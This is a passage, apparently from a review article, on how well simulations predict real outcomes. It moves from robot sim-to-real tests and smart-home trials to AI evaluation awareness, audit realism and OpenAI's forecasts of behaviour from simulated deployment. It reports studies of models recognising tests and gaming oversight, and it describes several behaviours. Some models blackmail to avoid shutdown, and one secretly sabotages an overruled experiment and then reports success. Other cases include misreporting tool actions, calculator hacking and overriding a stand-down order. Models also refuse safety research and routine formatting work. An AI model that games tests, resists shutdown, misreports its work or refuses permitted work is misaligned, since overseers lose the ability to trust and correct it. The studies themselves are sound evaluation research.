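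To measure how well the simulation predicted reality, they calculated the ordinary correlation between simulated and real success rates across the nine programs, which they called the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient. With the settings from a 2019 international competition, it was only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates differed widely on the robot, so the simulated scores were little help in telling which program was better.

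One cause was that the virtual robot slid along walls when it hit them, a convenience borrowed from video games. The programs had learned to take shortcuts by driving into walls, but the real robot stopped when it touched anything. When the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also rewards short routes, the number of pairs of programs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five out of 36.

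The higher figure is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers tried various settings and kept the one that worked best for these nine programs in this room. Still, the fix worked by removing one false rule that the programs could exploit, not by making the room look better. The researchers also tried adding random errors to the robot's movements, since real motors are imprecise, but the correlation was highest without them. They suspect their model of the errors was wrong. But some visual detail did matter, because deleting 5 per cent of the triangles in the virtual room reduced the correlation by 23 per cent. Kadian and colleagues concluded that we should judge simulators mainly by how well they predict results, not by how realistic they are.

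### Training with less physics

Robots can also be trained in simulation, and less realistic simulations have sometimes worked better for this. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained programs to steer four-legged robots through buildings in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the legs 240 times a second, while the simple kind ignored the legs and moved the robot straight to wherever its chosen speed and direction would take it.

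They then tried the programs on Spot, a dog-sized robot made by Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that none of the programs had seen. The program trained without leg physics reached its goal in all 15 runs. Two others, trained with leg physics in different simulators, succeeded in 40 per cent and about two-thirds of their runs, and often got stuck near obstacles.

Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulation ran much faster, so its program got about ten times as much practice in less than half the time. The programs trained with physics also adapted to the peculiarities of their simulator. One succeeded in 49.8 per cent of runs in the simulator it had trained in, but in only 22.3 per cent in another that used the same underlying physics engine.

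The simple simulation worked because Spot comes with its own software for moving its legs. The program only had to choose a speed and direction, so modelling the legs added unnecessary and partly wrong detail. Truong and colleagues accept that learning to walk, or to handle objects with fingers, requires realistic physics. Their result is also about training, and a simulator that trains robots well doesn't necessarily give accurate test scores. In this case the simple one came fairly close, with 93 per cent success in simulation and 100 per cent in the lobby.

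### Robot arms: right order, wrong rates

Most recent comparisons involve robot arms that pick up and move objects. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a virtual copy of a cheap 3D-printed arm and tested five control programs (policies) on both the copy and the real arm. The simulation ranked all five in the right order, which has a 1 in 120 chance of happening by guessing. However, it overstated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points.

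*SimFoundry* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. The table gives success rates for three policies on two tasks.

| Policy | Stacking dishes, simulated | Stacking dishes, real | Storing a marker pen, simulated | Storing a marker pen, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| π0 | 34% | 100% | 4% | 48% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 32% |

The simulation never reversed the policies' real order, although it gave different scores to two policies that both stacked real dishes perfectly. With only three policies, correlations as high as these (0.88 and 0.92) could easily be chance. π0 stored marker pens successfully 4 per cent of the time in simulation but about half the time in reality, so an engineer relying on the simulation would have wrongly rejected it for that task.

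*GSWorld* (2025) also understated success, with two policies averaging 41 and 43.5 per cent in simulation and 50 and 55 per cent in reality. But scores were slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), where the simulator is a model trained to predict the effects of the robot's actions. Developers therefore can't correct simulated scores with one general rule. Even within Hickok's set-up, the size of the error varied too much between policies for a single adjustment.

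Simulated and real results often correlate highly when researchers have adjusted the simulation carefully. The robotics company X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), after matching the appearance, physics and motor control of its simulated robots to the real ones. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested tasks with soft objects, and its lowest correlation was 0.897. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) has some of the strongest evidence. It compared its simulated scores for picking up objects with 752 real trials from a separate project and found a correlation of 0.96. Its results for opening and closing things were based on fewer real trials and were less certain.

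A simulator that predicts real performance well in one set-up may not do so in another. Hickok describes a retest of SIMPLER, an influential simulator that had ranked policies well in its original study. The retest covered three simulators, five policies and 1,115 new real trials, and SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one. In another study that Hickok cites, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90 when researchers had built the virtual objects and scene carefully, and 0.51 with a default reconstruction. Physical detail probably matters more here than it did for Spot's choice of direction, because these robots have to grip things and a wrong shape or weight can change whether they succeed.

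If developers keep adjusting a policy until it does well in a close virtual copy of one kitchen, they may be improving it only for that copy. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) instead tests each skill in many automatically generated scenes, which makes it harder for a policy to succeed by fitting the details of one.

### When does a simulated pass hold up?

Correlations describe how well a simulation compares systems. A developer may also want to know whether one particular pass can be trusted. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, call a simulated pass that fails in reality a false clearance, and define its risk as

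P(failure in the real setting | pass in simulation)

They measured this risk in a home with smart lights by sending commands to switch the lights on or off, then checking the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as a twentieth of a second. A camera recorded what the lights actually did. The simulator had passed all 240 trials by every definition of success.

| Definition of success | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
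|---|---|
| The system shows the change as soon as the command returns | 240 of 240 |
| The system shows the change after the set delay | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the change after the set delay | 42 of 240 |
| The light ends up in the right state | 0 of 240 |

All the failures the camera caught happened when a light was switched off and checked within a quarter of a second. Few people would mind so short a delay, but an agent that checks immediately may act on false information, and the delay could matter more with a heater or a lock. The simulation treated switching off as instantaneous, so it was reliable about the end result but wrong about the light's state during the delay.

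The failures followed a pattern. Zhan and colleagues used earlier trials to estimate the risk of failure according to the type of success, the direction of the switch and the devices involved. They then predicted failures in a set-up where a door sensor controlled a lamp, which they had not yet measured physically. The passes in this test came from the home's real software running with virtual devices, not from the simulator. In all 11 sessions, their predictions beat those of a simpler model that used only the set-up and the delay. In the last eight sessions, the researchers kept conditions stable by controlling the room's lighting, and in seven of these a table of each device's past response times predicted failures better still.

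In an office and a second home with different equipment, nothing that passed in simulation failed in reality, whether judged by what the system showed or by the light's final state. The software at these sites waited for a device to confirm a change before showing it, so it could not be wrong in the way the first home's software was. The researchers did not test the table's third definition there because the cameras could not time events to a fraction of a second.

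Zhan and colleagues also checked whether a second simulator would detect the first one's mistakes. They compared both with 160 of the trials from the first home. The second simulator couldn't represent the shortest delay, which left 120 trials that both could assess by the camera's definition. Both simulators passed all 120, but the camera showed that 21 had failed.

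## What happens when an AI model can tell a test from real use?

A language model reads the whole test as text, including any clues that it is a test, and those clues can change what it does, whereas a smart light takes the same time to switch off whether or not anyone is testing it. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or can recognise, that it is being tested. The term covers three different things: a model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked, it may raise the possibility of a test unprompted, and it may act differently because it suspects one.

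Only a change in behaviour directly biases the result. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share p of test runs, and wrongly suspects one in a share q of the same tasks in deployment. It misbehaves at a rate a when it suspects a test and at a rate b when it doesn't. Then

measured rate − deployment rate = (p − q)(a − b)

If p is 60 per cent, q is 10 per cent, a is 2 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the test gives a misbehaviour rate of 5.2 per cent, and the rate in deployment is 9.2 per cent. If the model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested, a − b would be zero, and the test would be unbiased even if the model recognised it every time.

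The bias can also make a model look worse than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) points out that a model might behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences, as some World of Warcraft players did when they spread the plague. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately underperform, or cheat.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), by Nayan and colleagues, studied open language models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the study found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

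### Telling tests from real use when asked

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first paper to systematically measure whether models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which ones came from tests. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

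Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and a new set of 746 transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

These scores depend partly on how researchers collect the transcripts. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Differences between the models that wrote the deployment transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like those transcripts seemed, which was enough to change how the compared models ranked.

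Whether a model classes a transcript as a test also depends on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues questioned GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two of the benchmarks, which consist of realistic work tasks. It classed at most 5 per cent as tests when asked about the likely motivation behind them, but more than 89 per cent when asked where they came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task that somebody really needed done.

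Li and colleagues treat how often a model recognises a test when asked as an upper limit on how often it does so unasked, because a model that can't spot a test when told to look for one is unlikely to spot it while doing another task. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also notes that asking afterwards doesn't show whether the model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

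### What shows inside the model and in its words

Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes tests from real use without asking it, by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated the average difference in activations between the two, then measured how far new prompts shifted the activations in the same direction. At the best layer of each model, this measure separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

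The difference may partly reflect style. Benchmark questions are tidier than real messages, so a model could represent "this looks like an exam question" without representing anything about being observed. Heidari and colleagues checked that a random direction didn't separate the prompts as well, but this control doesn't rule out style as an explanation.

At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers did, with correlations below 0.19 in absolute value. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, a method called steering, the models mentioned being tested more often. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes, although it rarely seems to without steering.

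Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*, the model's activations suggested that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5 per cent showed awareness only in the activations and 0.8 per cent only in the text.

Unprompted mentions are therefore best read as a minimum, and their rate varies widely with the setting. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5 per cent of their written reasoning traces in every condition. Li and colleagues cite much higher figures from alignment tests, which look for harmful or disobedient behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of one set of runs, and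 the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

Evaluators have already discounted some of their own results because of high rates of test awareness. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Transformer, by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the independent evaluator Apollo Research had found so much test awareness in the model that it said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

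OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. A model can do a lot of verbalized metagaming without any oversight gaming, so frequent metagaming is a reason to doubt a result but doesn't show that the result is wrong.

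### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The simplest way to find out is to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison. It follows up a 2025 study in which models in invented scenarios sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In one new scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment, but the project lead has overruled it. Twelve models each went through this scenario 20 times.

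Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it put zeros in place of the data the experiment needed and reported that everything had gone well. It sabotaged 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test (58 per cent) and 4 of the 8 in which it didn't (50 per cent). With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

A large difference would still only be a correlation. Consider an invented model whose suspicions have no effect on its behaviour, tested on two kinds of scenario:

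| Scenario | Runs | Runs that mention a test | Misbehaviour rate, with or without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 80 | 5% |
| Subtle | 100 | 20 | 30% |

Of the 100 runs in which the model mentions that it may be in a test, 10 end in misbehaviour, compared with 25 of the 100 runs without such a mention. A researcher who pooled the runs might conclude that suspicion makes the model behave better, when in fact crude scenarios make it both more suspicious and more likely to refuse. Misbehaviour could also lead to the mention, if a model already heading towards a harmful action writes that the situation is probably only a test.

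Researchers can get better evidence by changing how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers in a betting task. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. The note clearly caused the change, but telling a model about a test isn't the same as the model working it out for itself, and the note may have acted as a warning to be careful.

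Steering changes a model's activations directly, without telling it anything. When Anthropic suppressed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This is consistent with awareness having restrained the model. But the same activations might also help it notice real fraud, so suppressing them could make it less careful for reasons unrelated to tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards or away from test awareness and found that the size and direction of the change in safety behaviour varied between models.

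Another method is to edit the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites two experiments with different results. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about tests, the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. If a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour without appearing in its reasoning, deleting mentions of tests won't remove that effect.

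The kind of test the model suspects may also matter. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability. An average over all mentions of a test would hide this difference.

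Many models may hardly change their behaviour when they can tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent. So a − b in the formula can be negative, positive or close to zero, and developers have to estimate it for each model and each kind of behaviour.

### An unrealistic environment or an unusual task

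A model may suspect it is being tested because the simulation is badly made, for example if the files are too tidy or a tool returns something no real program would. It may also suspect a test because the task itself is strange, as when an assistant finds proof of a crime on its first morning. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call the first environment-driven awareness and the second task-driven awareness.

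Better simulation can make a test's environment more realistic, but the task itself may still raise suspicion, because the most worrying behaviour only matters in high-stakes situations that models seldom meet in deployment. Souly and colleagues argue that task-driven suspicion does less damage to a test, because a model that met the same strange situation in real use would probably be suspicious there too. In the formula, p and q would both be high, so the difference between them would be small.

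In the case study, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. It used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the output of every software tool that the tested model calls. The researchers found that Petri's standard version often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They therefore studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, communicates with its underlying model, and built a more realistic set-up that copied Claude Code's tools and instructions.

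To separate the environment from the task, Souly and colleagues started with logs of their own staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each log, and the auditor simulated a session with the same task. The researchers then showed models a simulated session and a real one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. The simulated environment was therefore hard to recognise when the tasks were ordinary.

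The sabotage scenarios were easier to spot, even in the same environment. The models' explanations for their choices often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly finds that awareness in open models depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was.

The researchers also counted how often models raised the possibility of a test during the sabotage scenarios without being asked:

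| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was slightly better at identifying them when asked, so a developer who looked only at mentions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better at recognising tests. The counts also include remarks that someone might be trying to trick the model, and passing mentions after which the model treated the situation as real. GPT-5 had a rate of zero, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

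None of the four models tested sabotaged the research. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but people read a sample of them and found only false alarms. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the test would miss a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of not being caught. UK AISI again found no unprompted sabotage in later tests of newer models. But in tests of whether a model would continue sabotage that had already begun, Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time.

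In the case study's simulation, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also twice refused to help the Institute's staff with real work, once when someone asked it to format text describing the test scenarios. These two incidents are too little field data to establish a rate, but they show that the refusals also happen outside the simulation.

### Making a test harder to recognise

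Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri's audits more realistic. They measured success mainly by the realism win rate, the share of pairings in which a judge, another copy of the model being tested, ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a deployment transcript. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that the judge found the tests as realistic as real use.

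The first method, critique refinement, uses extra computing power on everything the auditor does. Before sending a message or a tool result, the auditor writes four drafts. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft and explains what would make it look more like real use, and the auditor revises it. Each draft goes through this twice. The copy then compares the revised drafts in a knockout tournament, and the auditor sends the winner.

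The other method, DISH, applies to coding. It runs the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, rather than an imitation, and intercepts the traffic between the agent and the model. The model receives the real instructions, tool descriptions and system reminders, while the auditor still controls what happens. The table shows the realism win rates for each method and the standard audit.

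| Tested model | 149 mixed scenarios: standard | 149 mixed scenarios: critique refinement | 24 coding scenarios: standard | 24 coding scenarios: DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement and DISH each helped every model, but there were so few coding scenarios that only the gains from DISH for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining the two methods on the coding scenarios worked better than using either alone, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9 per cent. Critique refinement also reduced unprompted mentions of a test, while DISH left them roughly unchanged.

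All these figures are far from parity, and the strangeness of the tasks is only part of the reason. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had it simulate the rest, so the real and simulated sessions began with the same request. Even so, neither method alone got above 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. This seems to conflict with the near-chance recognition in the UK case study, but the two studies used different models, simulations and sessions. Newer models may be better at telling simulated sessions from real ones.

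The realism win rate depends on the judge as well as on the test. In one set of standard audits, it was 66 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 12 per cent with Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent with Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 usually ranked the simulated conversations as more realistic than the real ones, which reflects Haiku's judgement more than the quality of the audits. The measure is closer to perceived realism than to fidelity. It also doesn't show why the judge preferred the real transcript, so an odd file name could lower the score as much as an absurd plot.

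Another problem with critique refinement is that copies of the same model criticise the drafts, choose the winner and score the finished transcript. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting that model's criteria for realism. Those criteria matter if the aim is to keep that model from detecting a test, but they may not match what real users do.

### What more realistic tests find

If models simply behaved better when they recognised a test, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. After critique refinement, an overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. In a subset of about 50 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.23 to 0.35 on a 0-to-1 scale.

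The refined audits were different tests from the standard ones, so these results don't establish that three models had been suppressing bad behaviour and one hadn't. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that in the refined audits the users' harmful intentions were less obvious, the pressure to act was lower, and the build-up was slower. The refined audits were also longer, and the share of GPT-5.5's audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18 to 72 per cent.

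The main change in Sonnet 4.6 was that it complied with harmful requests that looked legitimate. In one scenario, it acted as the shopping assistant for an illegal online drug market. The standard audit made the market's purpose explicit and began with a bare request for MDMA, which Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined version, the instructions read like those for ordinary shopping software, and the customer chatted about wanting sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the market and returned a ranked list of sellers, then wrote one turn later that it should have stopped at the first message. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions.

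Opus 4.8 more often misreported its own work. In one audit, it told a director that a notice had gone to two people, when it had no email tool and had only written a file. The longer audits had more tools and steps, which gave it more chances to misreport its work. Some also added approval rules, so a model could break rules that the standard versions didn't have.

GPT-5.5's score fell largely because the refined audits no longer provoked drastic action. In one scenario, the model monitors pollution at a power station and can alert the regulator. In the standard audit, it finds falsified readings, managers order it to stand down, and it then learns that a false report is due in an hour. It overrides the order and sends a second alert. In the refined audit, no emission limit has been broken, the plant manager is available, and nobody orders it to do anything. GPT-5.5 raises one authorised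 alert and writes up its concerns. We can't tell from this comparison how it would have reacted to the original emergency in a more convincing setting.

To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers would have to keep the events the same and change only the clues that give the test away. DISH comes closer to this because it mainly changes the software around the model. The results were again mixed. The score for concerning behaviour rose slightly for most models, and from 0.31 to 0.41 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it fell slightly for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Lindner and colleagues, cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues, used more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave, and the sabotage they measured fell to nearly zero. They changed both at once, so we don't know how much of the fall was due to realism.

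Making an audit more realistic can draw it away from what it is meant to test. Refined audits followed their test instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, where the score for adherence fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A few of the GPT-5.5 audits consisted of routine work until the turns ran out and never reached the situation they were supposed to test. An audit like that could have an excellent realism win rate and provide no evidence about how the model handles temptation. The drift doesn't fully explain the fall in GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour, though, because that behaviour fell by almost the same amount in the audits that stayed on the subject.

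Developers who want to find as many failures as possible may do better with less realistic tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used a similar amount of computing to let the auditor back up and try again, for 235 turns instead of 30. The worst behaviour this uncovered was more concerning than what critique refinement found, but the transcripts containing it were usually much easier to recognise as tests.

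To estimate how often a model will misbehave in deployment, a developer also needs to know how often each situation arises, which neither kind of audit measures. Suppose a model complies with 1 per cent of blunt harmful requests and 20 per cent of disguised ones. If nine in ten harmful requests from real users are blunt, it will comply with 2.9 per cent overall. If only half are blunt, it will comply with 10.5 per cent. The developer couldn't find out which mixture to expect by making each simulated request more convincing.

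## Can a simulation forecast an AI model's behaviour after release?

A developer replacing one chatbot model with another can get a realistic mixture of requests from real users' recorded conversations with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed such conversations with new OpenAI models, estimated how often each model would misbehave, and checked the estimates against real use after release. They call this method deployment simulation.

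### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and discard the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then use another language model, the grader, to measure how often each known kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
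5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model three questions about a tax form, and the third question is sampled. The new model sees all three questions and the old model's first two answers, then writes its own third answer. The simulation stops there, so it doesn't need a user simulator to write the person's messages, but it can't show how the person would have reacted to the new answer. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

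Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine included lying about what a tool had done.

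Because the same grader produced the forecast and the outcome, some of its errors cancel out. If it misses half the harassment in both, the two rates can match exactly while the true rate is twice as high. The study therefore tests whether a simulation can forecast the grader's results. It does not test how well the grader detects misbehaviour, which OpenAI had examined in earlier work.

### Forecasts and outcomes

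The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses real prompts that have made earlier models misbehave. They limited the comparison to disallowed content, which both methods cover, and to cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), and the standard test did so in 7 (54 per cent).

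Three of the standard test's six misses involved extremism. None of the models had produced any extremist content in that test, so it predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as an error. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is smaller than in the headline figures, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10 for the standard test. When smaller changes are included, the scores are 20 of 27 and 16 of 27.

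A simulation could correctly forecast the direction of a change in behaviour but get its size wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, harassment rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000 replies in simulation, but from 32.0 to 70.4 in real use.

Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 pairs of a category and a model, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

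The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast would have required no simulation and gives a correlation of about 0.87.

The table shows some of the rates behind these figures, per 100,000 replies.

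| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what tools did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts would have been very useful to a developer, especially the warning that misreporting of tools would triple. The last, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. The forecast suggested that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The simulation also underestimated 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and for a safety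 test, underestimates are worse than overestimates.

### Did it beat assuming no change?

Before GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the real outcome. For a forecast rate p and a real rate q, the penalty per reply is

−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

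and a lower average penalty across the 20 categories is better. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 categories, but its average was slightly higher.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. After looking, it found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured the simulation. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

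| Version | Against the previous model's rates | Against the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Only the first row is strictly a forecast, and it did not significantly beat either alternative. The second is still a fair test, since nobody had seen the outcomes, but it used a better simulation than the developer had at release. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the standard test shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the data.

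The comparison with the previous model's rates doesn't prove that the simulation adds nothing, because a few common categories dominate the average. An equally large loss on invented facts cancelled the simulation's large gain on misreporting tools, so calculator hacking determined which method did better overall. The invented-facts category may also be the least reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms in that category.

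Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. But this split favours the simulation in the first group, where the old rates are by definition wrong by at least that factor, and favours the old rates in the second. A developer also can't know before release which group a category will fall into. The forecasts are probably most useful as a warning to look more closely when they predict a large change.

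### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real service does. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running the model on real conversations that users had had with it. Apart from chance, any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates of behaviour had to come from the simulated environment.

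Suppose the new model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies when it continues old conversations, 20 when it continues its own, and 40 in real use. The sample of conversations accounts for one factor of 2 and the environment for another, so the forecast of 10 is a quarter of the real rate. If the real rate had also been 10, the forecast would have been right, but only because the two errors cancelled.

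For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the real service, and they have since fixed this. As with the virtual robot that slid along walls, the problem was how the simulation worked, even though its conversations were real.

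Using more recent conversations might reduce the other part of the error. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, but later found that the typical category varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. That variation may partly reflect changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions and other settings after release, so it may not all be due to users.

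### Simulating the tools

The environment is hardest to copy when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed by the time anyone replays the task. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator could consult the record of the original session, a database of other tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time and report the actual results.

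The realism win rate is how often a judge model, shown the same session with one real and one simulated ending, picked the simulated ending as the real one. The rate was 11.6 per cent with none of these aids and 49.5 per cent with all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues' best single method reached only 26 per cent, but their auditor had to invent whole conversations, whereas here everything before the final turn was real.

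The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, though they also improved the judge. OpenAI reports somewhat lower results for newer models, with 42 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

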